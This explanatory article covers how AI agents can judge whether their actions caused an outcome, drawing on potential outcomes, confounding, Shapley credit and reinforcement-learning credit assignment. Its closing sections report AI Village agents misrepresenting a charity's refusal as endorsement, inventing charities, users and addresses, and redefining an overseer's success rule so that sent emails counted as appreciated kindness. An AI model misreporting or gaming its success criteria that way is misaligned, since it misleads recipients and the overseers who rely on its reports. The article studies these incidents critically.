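# How AI agents judge whether their own actions caused an outcome

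## What it means for an action to have made a difference

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that takes actions with tools and observes some of their results. Many agents also have to judge how well they did, because they use that judgement to decide which approaches to repeat and which to drop. This is hard because other causes may have produced the result an agent sees after it acts. Statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1920s, mostly for medicines, school programmes and crops, and their vocabulary applies to AI agents almost unchanged.

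Suppose an agent advises 200 tenants who are behind on their rent, explaining the relief schemes open to them, drafting letters to landlords and proposing repayment plans. A month later, 140 of them (70%) are out of arrears. If 130 of the 200 (65%) would have cleared their arrears without the agent, through a late pay cheque, a relative's loan or a private deal with the landlord, then the agent made the difference for a net 10 people, not 140. These figures are invented, and in a real case the agent would see only the 140, because nobody can observe how many tenants would have cleared their arrears without it.

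### Two outcomes for every person

Each tenant has two potential outcomes: Y(1) if the agent advises the tenant, and Y(0) if it does not. Each outcome equals 1 if the tenant is out of arrears and 0 if the tenant is still behind. The treatment effect for a tenant is Y(1) − Y(0). The average effect is the mean of these differences across all tenants, which here is 70% − 65%, or 5 percentage points. Jerzy Neyman first used this potential-outcome notation in 1923, and *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies* (Rubin, 1974) applied the idea beyond randomised experiments.

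The word "net" matters. Advice can backfire, for instance when a formal letter sours an informal deal with the landlord. Two quite different groups of tenants fit the same totals:

| With advice | Without advice | Effect | Tenants, if advice harms nobody | Tenants, if advice harms 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out of arrears | Out of arrears | 0 | 130 | 115 |
| Out of arrears | Still behind | +1 | 10 | 25 |
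| Still behind | Out of arrears | −1 | 0 | 15 |
| Still behind | Still behind | 0 | 60 | 45 |

If 140 tenants clear their arrears with the agent and 130 would without it, the agent could have helped 10 people, or helped 25 and hurt 15. Both cases produce the same percentages of tenants clearing their arrears, so even someone who knew those percentages exactly could not tell which case was true.

In practice even the second percentage is missing. Nobody can observe both potential outcomes for the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect on that unit. This is now usually called the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference, the name Holland (1986) gave it in *Statistics and Causal Inference*. Once the agent has advised a tenant, Y(1) is what happened, and Y(0) is the counterfactual outcome, what would have happened to the same tenant without the advice. In a table with a row for each person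 and columns for Y(1) and Y(0), the data fill exactly half the cells.

Holland also insisted that an effect is always relative to some alternative. "Without the agent" could mean that the tenant gets no advice, reads a leaflet, or phones a housing charity. Each alternative has its own Y(0), so the same advice may improve the outcome by 5 points compared with no advice but not at all compared with phoning the charity. Holland preferred measuring the effects of causes (what does this advice do?) to looking for the causes of an effect (why did this tenant recover?). An agent that looks back over a finished case tends to face the second question, which is harder and raises the problem of dividing credit among joint causes.

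The notation relies on two assumptions. The first is that a tenant's outcome does not depend on whether the agent advises somebody else. A relief fund with a fixed budget would violate this assumption. If the agent's tenants apply first and empty the fund, other tenants lose out, and comparing the two groups overstates how much the agent helped. The second assumption is that "advice" means one definite thing. If some tenants get a ten-minute walkthrough and others get a template letter, there are two treatments, and a single average combines their effects.

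### Why before and after is not enough

Comparing a person with the same person earlier does not fill in the missing half of the table. The tenant was behind in March, the agent gave advice, and the tenant was not behind in April, but this does not show what would have happened in April without the advice. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains the problem using someone whose headache goes away after they take an aspirin. The person before and the person after count as two separate units, each with two potential outcomes. Only two of those four outcomes are observed, the earlier one without aspirin and the later one with it. The outcome needed to judge the aspirin's effect, whether the headache would have gone by now without it, is still missing.

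A before-and-after comparison works only if nothing would have changed without the action. Sometimes that is a reasonable assumption. In Holland's example, someone flicks a switch and a light comes on, and few people would need a control group to conclude that the switch caused it. They assume that the room would have stayed dark if nobody had touched the switch, and that earlier flicks have no lasting effect. A coding agent that reruns a failing test after changing one line can often make roughly the same assumptions, as long as the test doesn't pass and fail at random. An agent that helps people with money, health or work hardly ever can, because their circumstances change all the time.

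### What the gap between helped and unhelped people contains

Another option is to compare tenants the agent advised with tenants it did not. Write Z = 1 for the advised and Z = 0 for the rest, and E for an average. The raw gap in outcomes is

E[Y(1) | Z = 1] − E[Y(0) | Z = 0].

Add and subtract the same quantity, E[Y(0) | Z = 1], which is how the advised tenants would have done without advice. The gap then splits into two parts:

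{E[Y(1) | Z = 1] − E[Y(0) | Z = 1]} + {E[Y(0) | Z = 1] − E[Y(0) | Z = 0]}.

The left-hand bracket is the effect on the people who got the help, and the right-hand bracket is selection bias, which is how much the two groups would have differed if the agent had helped nobody. An observer can't tell from the raw gap how much of it comes from each.

Suppose the comparison group is 200 tenants in the same buildings who never contacted the agent, and half of them clear their arrears. The raw gap is 70% − 50% = 20 points. Of these, 5 are the agent's effect and 15 are selection bias, because 65% of the tenants who sought advice would have cleared their arrears anyway, compared with 50% of those who didn't. Or suppose the agent seeks out the hardest cases, and 75% of the tenants it leaves alone clear their arrears. The gap is then −5 points, so the agent looks harmful even though its effect is still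 5 points.

Selection can make an action appear to have an effect when it has none. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) gives a simple example in which smoking marijuana is assumed not to affect how long people live. People decide for themselves whether to smoke, and if their other behaviour affects both that choice and their health, smokers can still die younger on average.

Choosing well whom to help also distorts the gap. *A First Course in Causal Inference* simulates 500 patients and a treatment that does harm on average, with an effect of about −0.5 on a health score. A "perfect doctor" knows each patient's individual effect and treats only those the treatment will not harm. The treated patients then score 2.17 higher than the untreated. A "clueless doctor" who flips a coin for each patient gets a gap of −0.55, close to the true average effect. For the perfect doctor,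 the formula above gives an expected gap of about 2.29, of which 0.64 is real benefit to the treated patients and 1.65 is selection bias, because the patients who gain from treatment were also healthier to begin with. This doctor does help the people treated, but the raw gap overstates that help more than threefold, and it is positive even though treating everyone would do harm on average.

Selection bias usually comes from confounding, where a third factor influences both whether the agent acts and how things turn out. For the tenants, a steady job is a plausible confounder because it may make people better organised to seek advice, and it certainly helps them pay. A set of kidney-stone records in the same textbook shows that confounding can reverse a comparison. Treatment 1 succeeded in 273 of 350 cases (78%) and treatment 0 in 289 of 350 (83%), so treatment 0 looks better. Yet treatment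 1 had the higher success rate for both small stones (93% to 87%) and large stones (73% to 69%). It looked worse overall because doctors gave it to 77% of the patients with large stones, which are harder to treat, and to only 24% of those with small ones.

Splitting the records by stone size removes that distortion, and an agent could likewise compare tenants with jobs only to other tenants with jobs. This works only for confounders that someone has thought of and recorded. The data can't show whether any others remain, which is why researchers prefer to assign help at random when they can.

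### Recovery that was coming anyway

Most of the 140 successes among the tenants are people who would have recovered regardless. This is normal, because colds end and arrears often get paid without help, and a helper who arrives partway through will be present for the improvement. The review *Why do ineffective treatments seem helpful?* points out that an illness that comes and goes gives patients and practitioners many chances to credit a useless treatment.

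People tend to ask for help when things are unusually bad, and unusually bad spells tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. This is regression to the mean, which Francis Galton described over a century ago after noticing that very tall parents have children who are, on average, shorter than they are. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* attributes it to random measurement error combined with extreme starting values, so the further a first reading is from the average, the bigger the expected move back. Without an equivalent comparison group, it is easy to mistake that move for the effect of a programme.

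Tenants facing eviction fit the first half of the pattern. *Understanding & Measuring the Consequences of Evictions Using Linked Datasets*, by Collinson, Humphries and colleagues, uses linked records from Chicago and New York and finds that tenants' earnings fall and their unpaid bills rise in the run-up to an eviction filing. An agent that steps in then meets people near a low point. Their situation will not necessarily improve afterward, because the paper also finds that eviction itself makes it worse.

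People's tendency to seek help at their worst explains less of a typical improvement than one might guess, at least in the best direct test. *Not just spontaneous remission* (Huhn, Hentati Isacsson and colleagues, 2026) studied 8,744 patients of a Swedish online psychiatry clinic between the day they referred themselves and the day treatment began, a median of 51 days. Most symptom scores fell before any treatment. Average depression scores fell from 25.5 to 23.1 on a 54-point scale, and insomnia scores fell further.

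If patients had signed up when their symptoms peaked and then drifted back to their usual level, those who waited longer should have improved more. In the researchers' simulation of this drift, a patient's distance from their usual level shrinks by about 2% a day, leaving roughly 55% after a month, and waiting time accounts for at least 60% of the average drop in symptoms. In the real data, waiting time accounted for about 19% of the drop for depression and 8% for insomnia, though it reached half for depressive symptoms in patients who had come about something else. Most of the drop therefore happened regardless of the wait. People may overstate symptoms to get help or feel better after talking to a clinician, and some of the drop may be measurement error, but the data could not separate these explanations.

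Waiting a while before taking the "before" reading would not fix the problem for an agent, because much of the drop comes from that reading being the first. A tenant's rent ledger is fairly safe from this, unlike what the tenant types in the first message about how desperate things are.

*The Effects of Emergency Rental Assistance During the Pandemic* (Collinson, DeFusco and colleagues, 2024) examined a real counterpart to the tenant example, five American programmes that gave households $1,000 to $3,400. The programmes chose recipients by lottery, so the losers show what would have happened to the winners without the money. Winners were 6 to 13 percentage points more likely to pay their rent in full soon afterwards. Their credit records also improved over the following months, but so did the losers', and after ten months the two groups' finances were nearly indistinguishable. Someone who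 followed only the winners would have wrongly credited the money with improving their credit records as well.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

An agent can check its own logs to see whether it did the work, such as sending the letter. A follow-up message or a rent ledger can show whether things turned out well. To judge whether its work caused that outcome, the agent also needs Y(0), the outcome if it had not acted, which no record of the case contains.

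A trial in Camden, New Jersey, distinguishes the three unusually clearly. A local coalition of healthcare providers ran a nationally admired programme that sent nurses, social workers and health workers to patients who were repeatedly hospitalised. Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Health Care Hotspotting*, randomly assigned 800 such patients to the programme or to usual care.

Within 180 days, 62.3% of the programme's patients were back in hospital, against 61.7% of the patients with usual care. The programme's patients had received plenty of attention, with 95% having at least three contacts with staff and the average patient receiving 7.6 home visits. Their chance of a hospital admission was also 38 percentage points lower in the six months after enrolment than in the six months before. Finkelstein told MIT News that if you looked only at the treated patients, "it would look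 like the program caused a huge reduction in readmissions." But admissions fell just as steeply among the patients with usual care.

The before-and-after figure also depended on which period counted as "before". When the researchers used the period 12 to 18 months before enrolment as the baseline, the chance of admission had gone up by 29 points, so the same programme with the same patients could look like a success or a failure. The randomised comparison is uncertain too, with a margin of error that runs from a drop of 6 points to a rise of almost 8. It rules out the large benefits people had hoped for, but not a benefit the size of the tenant agent's 5 points.

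Even the amount of work done can depend on how it is defined. *Digital health tools and point solutions* (Langer, Shaw and Glover, 2026) describes an illustrative diabetes programme responsible for 960 people. The vendor tries to contact 900 of them and reaches 300, of whom 50 interact with the service. Its "engagement rate" is 94%, 31% or 5%, depending on which of these groups it counts, and none of these rates measures whether anyone's diabetes improved.

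An action can also make a difference when the outcome is bad. If a tenant still owes two months' rent after getting an agent's advice, the case counts as a failure, but the advice worked if the debt would otherwise have reached four months.

### The loop

These confusions matter for an agent because it uses its judgement of one action when choosing later ones. It advises a tenant, observes some of what follows, judges whether the advice worked, and stores the judgement in its memory, meaning the records or written lessons that it reads before later tasks. Because the agent can't observe Y(0), the outcome without its advice, it can misjudge whether the advice worked and then repeat the error when it advises the next tenant.

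Suppose an AI agent advises tenants who are behind on rent. It proposed repayment plans to tenants with steady wages, and 80% of them caught up, the same share that would have done so without the plan. It helped tenants without work apply to a relief fund, and 45% of them caught up, compared with the 30% who would have done so without help. The relief-fund help therefore raised the share who caught up by 15 percentage points, while the repayment plans made no difference. If the agent records only success rates, it will rank repayment plans above relief-fund applications and offer a repayment plan to the next tenant without work.

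## Dividing credit among several causes

So far the agent has been the only one helping. But a tenant who writes to an AI agent may also have a caseworker at a housing charity, and the landlord's decisions affect the outcome too. If the tenant keeps the home, even knowing exactly what would have happened without each of them would not settle how to divide the credit.

In an invented case, a relief scheme pays off a tenant's arrears, and the tenant keeps the home, if the landlord (L) agrees to take part and either the agent (A) or a caseworker (C) sends a hardship letter. All three act, and the tenant stays. G(S) is the outcome when only the parties in the set S act. It is 1 (the tenant keeps the home) if S contains L and at least one of A and C, and 0 (the tenant loses it) otherwise. Three well-known rules divide the credit differently, even though nothing in the case is uncertain.

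### The but-for test

The but-for test, familiar from law, asks whether the outcome would have happened but for one party's action. It compares two potential outcomes, holding everyone else's behaviour fixed:

but-for credit of i = G(all) − G(all without i).

Without the landlord's agreement (L), the tenant would have lost the home, so L gets 1. Either the agent's letter (A) or the caseworker's letter (C) would have been enough without the other, so A and C each get 0. The test gives neither letter any credit, even though the tenant would have lost the home if neither had been written.

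Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when more than one cause was present and any one of them would have been enough. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give the example of an election won 11–0. Changing any single vote leaves the result the same, so by the but-for test no voter caused the victory.

The test has the opposite problem when several causes were each necessary, because it gives out too much credit. Suppose the caseworker never wrote. Then the tenant loses the home without the landlord and also loses it without the agent, so each gets a credit of 1, and the credits for one home add up to 2. The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives the example of a debate won by two judges' votes to one. The winner and each judge in the majority can truthfully say that the win depended on them. These statements only cause trouble when somebody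 adds them up, as a funder might after the landlord and the agent's developer each report one home saved.

### Shapley values

The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 whose credits always add up to the total. Imagine the parties joining one at a time, and credit each with whatever changes when it joins. Then average over every possible order. With three parties there are six:

| Order of joining | Who completes the set that saves the home |
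|---|---|
| L, A, C | A |
| L, C, A | C |
| A, L, C | L |
| A, C, L | L |
| C, L, A | L |
| C, A, L | L |

The landlord makes the difference in four orders out of six and each letter-writer in one, so L gets 2/3 and A and C get 1/6 each. For n parties the general formula is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ G(S with i) − G(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of parties in it. For the agent only one set contributes, the one containing just the landlord, and its weight is 1! × 1! / 3! = 1/6.

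*It Pays to Brag?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) lists four conditions that only this formula meets. The credits must add up to the total, a party that never adds anything must get nothing, parties that always add the same amount must get the same credit, and a party's credit for two results taken together must equal the sum of its credits for each.

The agent's share depends heavily on what others do, even when its own work stays the same. If the caseworker had not written, the agent and the landlord would each have received 1/2 of the credit. The caseworker's letter reduces the agent's share to 1/6.

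### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern start from a different question: how far was this party from being decisive? They define the degree of responsibility as

1 / (N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of changes to the facts after which the outcome would depend on that party. A party that is not a cause at all gets 0. The landlord is already decisive, so N = 0 and L gets 1. The agent's letter becomes decisive if we take away the caseworker's, so N = 1 and A gets 1/2, as does C. In the 11–0 election five other voters would have to switch before one vote mattered, which gives each voter 1/6. In a 6–5 election each winning voter gets 1.

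| Rule | Landlord | Agent | Caseworker | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |

The but-for credits add up to 1 here only by coincidence. Degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1, because they are not shares of a whole.

Timing can also matter. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2 and Billy's is 0, because Billy's rock never hit anything. If the relief office approved the case on the agent's letter and the caseworker's letter arrived a day later, the caseworker's degree of responsibility would also be 0. The Shapley calculation above doesn't account for timing because G depends only on who acted. An agent would need to know which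 letter the office used, and its own log of sent letters doesn't include this information.

In legal scholarship, Richard Wright's NESS test fixes the but-for test by counting something as a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. The agent's letter counts as a cause because the letter and the landlord's agreement were enough together, and the agreement alone was not. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, compares this test with the definition of causation used to define degrees of responsibility.

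Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which depends on what a party knew at the time. The degree of blame is the degree of responsibility the party should have expected before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one has live bullets, and nobody knows which one. That marksman has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has blame 1/10. The same calculation applies to good outcomes. If the agent was sure of the landlord and thought the caseworker had a 50% chance of writing, its expected responsibility was ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 3/4.

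### The probability that the action was necessary

All of this assumes that someone knows G. Usually nobody does for an individual case, and the best anyone can offer is a probability. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, study the probability of necessity, which is the chance that the outcome would have failed to happen without the action, given that both in fact happened. In the notation of the previous section,

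PN = P( Y(0) = 0 | Z = 1, Y = 1 ).

Suppose the agent knows that the landlord agreed and the tenant stayed, but not whether a caseworker also wrote. If caseworkers write in 80% of such cases, the probability that the agent's letter was necessary is 20%.

Group data give only a range for PN. If there is no confounding, PN is at least (p₁ − p₀)/p₁, or 0 if that is negative, and at most min(p₁, 1 − p₀)/p₁, where p₁ is the success rate with the action and p₀ is the rate without it. For the 200 tenants of the previous section, with rates of 70% and 65%, the range runs from 5/70, about 7%, to 35/70, or 50%. Between 10 and 70 of the 140 successes therefore depended on the advice. If the advice never harms anyone, PN is exactly the lower figure, 1 in 14.

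Confounding shifts the estimate. Of the 200 tenants who never contacted the agent, only 50% cleared their arrears, and using that figure as p₀ gives (70 − 50)/70, or 29%. Tian and Pearl derive a correction for cases where the action never harms. It subtracts the success rate everyone would have had without treatment from the success rate of the untreated, divides the difference by the share of all people who were both treated and successful, and adds the result to the estimate. The correction here is (50 − 57.5)/35, or −21 percentage points, which brings the 29% back down to 7%.

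Courts have often asked whether an exposure at least doubles the risk of a harm before holding someone responsible. Without confounding, a doubled risk guarantees that the probability of necessity (PN) is at least 50%, which matches the legal standard of "more probable than not". The tenant agent multiplies the success rate by only 1.08. It makes a difference, but it could not show by this standard that it caused any particular tenant's recovery.

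### Sharing credit and choosing what to do

A rule that divides credit fairly can still be a poor guide to what to do. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued against using shares in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he imagines a hundred miners trapped by rising water. Lifting them out takes four people standing on a platform, and four others are ready to do it. You could join them as a fifth, or go elsewhere and save ten people alone. If you join, your equal share of the credit is 20 lives, which is more than ten. But the miners would have survived without you, so joining means that ten people die needlessly.

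In a second version, only four people can help, all four are needed, and you could save fifty people elsewhere. Your equal share of the hundred miners is now 25, so by that count you should save the fifty, and the hundred miners die. Parfit tries to repair the idea of shares by also counting how your joining changes everyone else's share. In the first version, your share falls from 20 lives to zero, because you took five from each of the other four. In the second, it rises from 25 to 100, because the other three shares depended on you. With this change, your share equals the difference you made, and Parfit accepts that each of the four rescuers counts as saving all hundred miners.

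The same objection applies to Shapley values. They give interchangeable rescuers equal credit, so they also produce shares of 20 and 25 lives, and comparing those shares with the ten or fifty lives that could be saved elsewhere leads to the same two mistakes.

Overdetermination is harder for Parfit. If two people shoot someone and either shot alone would have killed, neither shooter made a difference to whether the victim died. In 1984, Parfit answered that each acts wrongly as a member of a group that together does harm. In a later draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he withdrew this answer and held that we never need to appeal to what a group does together.

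The case for Shapley values comes largely from effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues that counterfactual impact, the value of the world with someone minus its value without them, gives strange results when several parties are involved. EA Forum's *Shapley values* article points to double counting and to coordination problems, which arise when each party ignores what would happen if the others didn't cooperate. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* adds that such miscounting can also lead to worse decisions. In the example of the two letters, if the agent and the caseworker each expect the other to write, each may conclude that its own letter would change nothing, so neither writes.

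Defenders of the counterfactual approach can answer that this is a bad forecast and the agent needs a better one. If there is an 80% chance that the caseworker will write, the agent's letter is worth 0.2 of a home, and the agent can weigh that against other uses of its time. It could also ask the caseworker. Once the others have firmly committed, the agent can treat their actions as fixed. It is then the only party left to credit, so its Shapley value equals the difference it makes. This answer seems right for choosing an action. Shapley values are still useful afterwards for dividing a payment or comparing track records, where credits that add up to more than the total cause problems.

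Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that no rule can always both divide credit fairly and lead someone who maximises their credit to choose the most valuable option. In their proof, the chooser can produce a tiny value alone or pick any of the other options, where somebody else produces a value of 1. For example, an agent could write a weak letter itself or leave the case to a caseworker who is already working on it and would write a strong one. Under fair credit, the agent gets all of the tiny value for writing the letter and nothing for leaving the case to the caseworker, so an agent that maximises its credit writes the weak letter.

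The proof covers every rule that distributes exactly the total, gives nothing to those who contribute to no option, and does not award extra credit for overlapping contributions. Dropping the last condition removes the conflict. For example, a rule can then split the total equally among everyone who could have contributed under any option. The agent's fraction is fixed in advance, so it can gain only by increasing the total. However, the agent also gets credit in cases where it did nothing.

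### How learning algorithms assign credit

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, making actions more likely when reward follows them. When a team shares one reward, a member that did nothing useful learns the same lesson as the one that did the work. *Difference rewards* address this by giving each member

D_i = G(all) − G(all without i),

which is the but-for test. The textbook *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces the idea to work by David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer in 2001. Adding to more than the total does no harm here, because nobody sums the rewards. The subtracted term does not depend on what member i does, so anything that raises D_i also raises the team's reward.

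In the letter case, the agent's difference reward is 0 when the caseworker also writes and 1 when the caseworker doesn't. Over many cases, the agent therefore learns how much its letters add, given how often the caseworker writes.

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, note two practical obstacles. Computing the subtracted term usually takes an extra simulation for each member, and somebody has to choose the default action that stands in for "without i". Their method, COMA, trains a separate network, the critic, to predict the team's reward Q from everyone's actions u in a situation s. It then compares the action a member took with the average over the actions that member might have taken, keeping the others' actions fixed:

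A_i = Q(s, u) − Σ π_i(u′) Q(s, u with i's action replaced by u′),

where π_i(u′) is the probability that member i takes action u′. Suppose the agent writes in 60% of cases, the landlord has agreed and the caseworker hasn't written. The predicted outcome is 1 with the letter and 0 without it, so the average is 0.6 and writing earns 0.4. If the caseworker has written, the average is already 1 and writing earns nothing. In battles in the computer game StarCraft, COMA's units did better on average than those trained with comparable methods.

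Chance must be treated separately, because a good result may not be due to any teammate. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) describes Alice, who plays football badly with a stranger, Megan, and wins because Megan is excellent. An ordinary algorithm compares the win with the result expected from an even match, so it credits everything Alice did. The paper's method instead compares the win with the result expected given how good Megan turned out to be. Since Megan's skill made a win likely anyway, Alice's play gets almost no credit.

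This works without a correction only if the hindsight information does not depend on the agent's action. For example, an agent judging its advice to a tenant could reasonably adjust for back pay the tenant unexpectedly received. But if the tenant claimed the back pay because the agent suggested it, adjusting for it would remove the effect the agent wants to measure.

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, write the split as an equation. They treat chance as a second player, called nature, and show that

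result = average result + effect of the agent's actions + effect of nature's actions.

Suppose the tenant agent gives advice half the time, at random. Tenants recover 70% of the time with advice and 65% without, or 67.5% on average. When an advised tenant recovers, the result counts as 100%, of which 67.5 points come from the average, 2.5 from skill and 30 from luck. When an advised tenant doesn't recover, skill still contributes 2.5 points and luck contributes −70. The agent therefore deserves the same credit either way, and this is what an agent that learns from individual outcomes most needs to know. But it can compute the split only if it already has good estimates of both recovery rates.

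### What recent training work gains

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) combines several of these ideas to divide credit among one agent's successive actions. The method replays a recorded episode with some actions swapped for those of a baseline policy, reusing the recorded chance events wherever the replay matches the original. It then averages the differences using Shapley's weights. In one test, the first of 100 actions leads either to a branch where the last action decides the reward or to one where a coin flip does. Several older methods did as well or better when the rewards had no extra noise, but the new method beat all of them when the noise was heavy.

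The researchers also show that the credit each step gets depends heavily on the baseline. In a small grid world, an agent needs 13 steps to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The steps earn nearly equal credit when compared with random behaviour, but those after the door earn almost nothing if the baseline is a navigator that knows the way and ignores walls. These results come from small simulated worlds, and in another test the method needed fewer episodes but no less simulation overall.

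*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes CCPO, a method for training pairs of language models in which a "Thinker" drafts reasoning and a "Solver" gives the final answer. CCPO credits the Thinker with the pair's score minus the score the Solver gets alone. Removing the Solver would leave no answer, so the Solver's reward combines the pair's score with its solo score. The solo score can be measured because the Solver can attempt a maths problem again without the Thinker's notes, but nobody can rerun a tenant's month without the agent's advice.

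The table compares CCPO with a shared reward under the same training algorithm, in percent of problems solved:

| Model | MATH500, shared | MATH500, CCPO | AMC23, shared | AMC23, CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

On MATH500, a set of 500 problems like those used in training, CCPO gained 1.0 to 2.2 points, or 5 to 11 problems. Each gain is small enough to be due to chance, though all four results are positive. AMC23 has only 40 problems, and the results there include both large gains and large losses. CCPO also used more computation, and with a different training algorithm it lowered one model's MATH500 score from 87.0 to 84.4. So far, crediting each model separately seems to produce a real but modest gain.

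The same researchers tried a variant that needs less computation, in which the two models rate their own and each other's contributions. An external check of the final answer supplies most of the reward, and the ratings can shift it by less than 0.2 on a scale from −1 to +1. On MATH500, this variant matched or beat CCPO in all three comparisons. Because the ratings affect the reward so little, the results are weak evidence of whether the models judged their contributions correctly.

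## What agents take as evidence that they helped someone

Every rule for dividing credit starts from a known outcome, such as a tenant keeping a home. An agent that works with people often doesn't know the outcome. It has the message it sent and perhaps a reply, some thanks or a rating, but very often it hears nothing back.

A sent message shows that the agent did something. This is better evidence than the agent's own word, since agents sometimes report work they never did, but the message may not have arrived, because the address may not exist. A reply shows that the message arrived, unless the reply is automatic. Thanks may mean that the person was pleased or was just being polite. A rating records how the exchange seemed to someone who chose to rate it. Silence has many possible explanations, including a spam filter, a busy week, annoyance, or a problem solved so well that the person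 forgot about the agent.

Useless advice can also get almost the same feedback as good advice if people with good outcomes are more likely to reply. Suppose the tenant agent asks all 200 of its tenants for feedback. Of those who have cleared their arrears, 40% reply, all with thanks. Of those still behind, 10% reply, all with complaints. If 140 tenants have cleared their arrears, the agent receives 56 thanks and 6 complaints, so 90% of its feedback is positive. If its advice had been useless, 130 tenants would have cleared their arrears anyway, and the agent would have received 52 thanks and 7 complaints, which is 88% positive.

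### A refusal that became an endorsement

The non-profit Sage runs AI Village, a public experiment in which language-model agents, each with its own computer and email account, share a group chat and pursue open-ended goals. On 20 October 2025 its co-creator, Adam Binksmith, told the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. They ended up having until the end of the month.

Two accounts describe what followed. AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025) is a timeline on the project's website, written by the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a warning that it may contain inaccuracies. For *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky went through the agents' emails and notes on behalf of the organisers.

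The agents built a web tool that checks which benefits a household might qualify for. Reddit blocked their attempts to advertise it, so on 28 October they began emailing charities and had written to more than 50 by the end of the day. Apart from automatic replies, only Heifer International answered. Two of its staff wrote separately, one to the agent Claude Opus 4.1 and one to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and both declined.

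Opus 4.1 correctly interpreted the refusal it received, but Sonnet 4.5 treated Heifer's refusal as evidence of approval. Heifer had written only that it couldn't accept the request and that its selection procedure was complex. Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that Heifer had declined but had engaged with the outreach, and that "this shows they read and reviewed our tool." It then told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it, and that this counted as "social proof", a marketing term for evidence that other people already approve of a product.

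The claim grew over dozens of emails. Sonnet 4.5 told the charity GiveDirectly that Heifer had tested the tool's loading speed, but another agent, o3, had run that test. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool, and made up one or two more charities that it said were joining. Claude 3.7 Sonnet said Heifer had praised the tool's potential in addiction recovery. Even Opus 4.1 eventually described the tool as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally".

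Opus 4.1 keeps notes that it reads with every prompt. According to Tekofsky, the notes contained both Sonnet 4.5's claim of social proof and Opus's own record of the rejection, with nothing to connect the two. Opus repeated the false claim even though the correct information was in its notes.

Sonnet 4.5's first step looks like a real misreading, because it appears in the agent's reasoning and not only in an email meant to persuade someone. The later embellishments look more like salesmanship than misjudgement. In another email campaign at around the same time, for a daily puzzle game, the Claude agents invented teachers and healthcare organisations that used the game, without first misreading a refusal. The reasoning behind one set of made-up user numbers was that such figures would "demonstrate relevance". Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive. All seven emails that Gemini 2.5 Pro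 sent were accurate, so not every model behaves this way.

The timeline lists one refusal, while Tekofsky found two. It also repeats the agent's mistake by saying that Heifer "had at least reviewed the screener". The model that wrote the timeline had first drawn this conclusion as an agent. The email counts differ mostly because the timeline covers emails to charities, of which it lists 60 to 70 or more, while Tekofsky counts about 300 attempts across the charity and puzzle campaigns.

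The timeline and Tekofsky also give different reasons for the silence. In the timeline, the likely explanation is that charities need days or weeks to answer. Tekofsky found that the agents had invented most of the 300 addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached a person. A lack of replies from addresses that don't exist is not evidence about the tool. The timeline also records that nobody used the tool, in which case it could not have reduced anyone's poverty, whatever Heifer thought of it.

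### Counting kindness by the sent folder

Two months later Binksmith gave the agents the goal of doing as many acts of kindness as they could from 22 to 26 December. They had to get confirmation that the recipient appreciated each act "for it to count". AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reproduces this message in full, above another timeline by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the same warning.

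The recipient's appreciation was a sensible definition of success for a thank-you note. The note is meant to please the recipient, so their appreciation is very close to the benefit itself.

The agents replaced Binksmith's rule with a check that didn't require hearing from the recipient. Under a procedure they called "Law M", they clicked Send, looked for Gmail's notice that the message had been sent, and then looked for the message in the Sent folder. The timeline lists 118 "verified" acts by the end of Christmas Eve and 157 on Christmas Day, mostly emails thanking programmers, researchers and bloggers. It is unclear whether 157 was one agent's tally or the whole group's. The timeline has only one confirmed positive response, a warm reply from a woman with a chair-caning business in Canada, so the score under Binksmith's rule was 1. The agents treated her reply as validation of the campaign.

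Raw logs show how this counting worked. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, Willison (2025) used the data behind the project's website to reconstruct an email that Claude Opus 4.5 sent on Christmas Day to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. The agent noted that its Sent folder had gone from 58 messages to 59 and declared "Act #3 COMPLETE". A log entry from 68 seconds earlier recorded that it had not yet clicked Send, so Pike could hardly have read the message by then.

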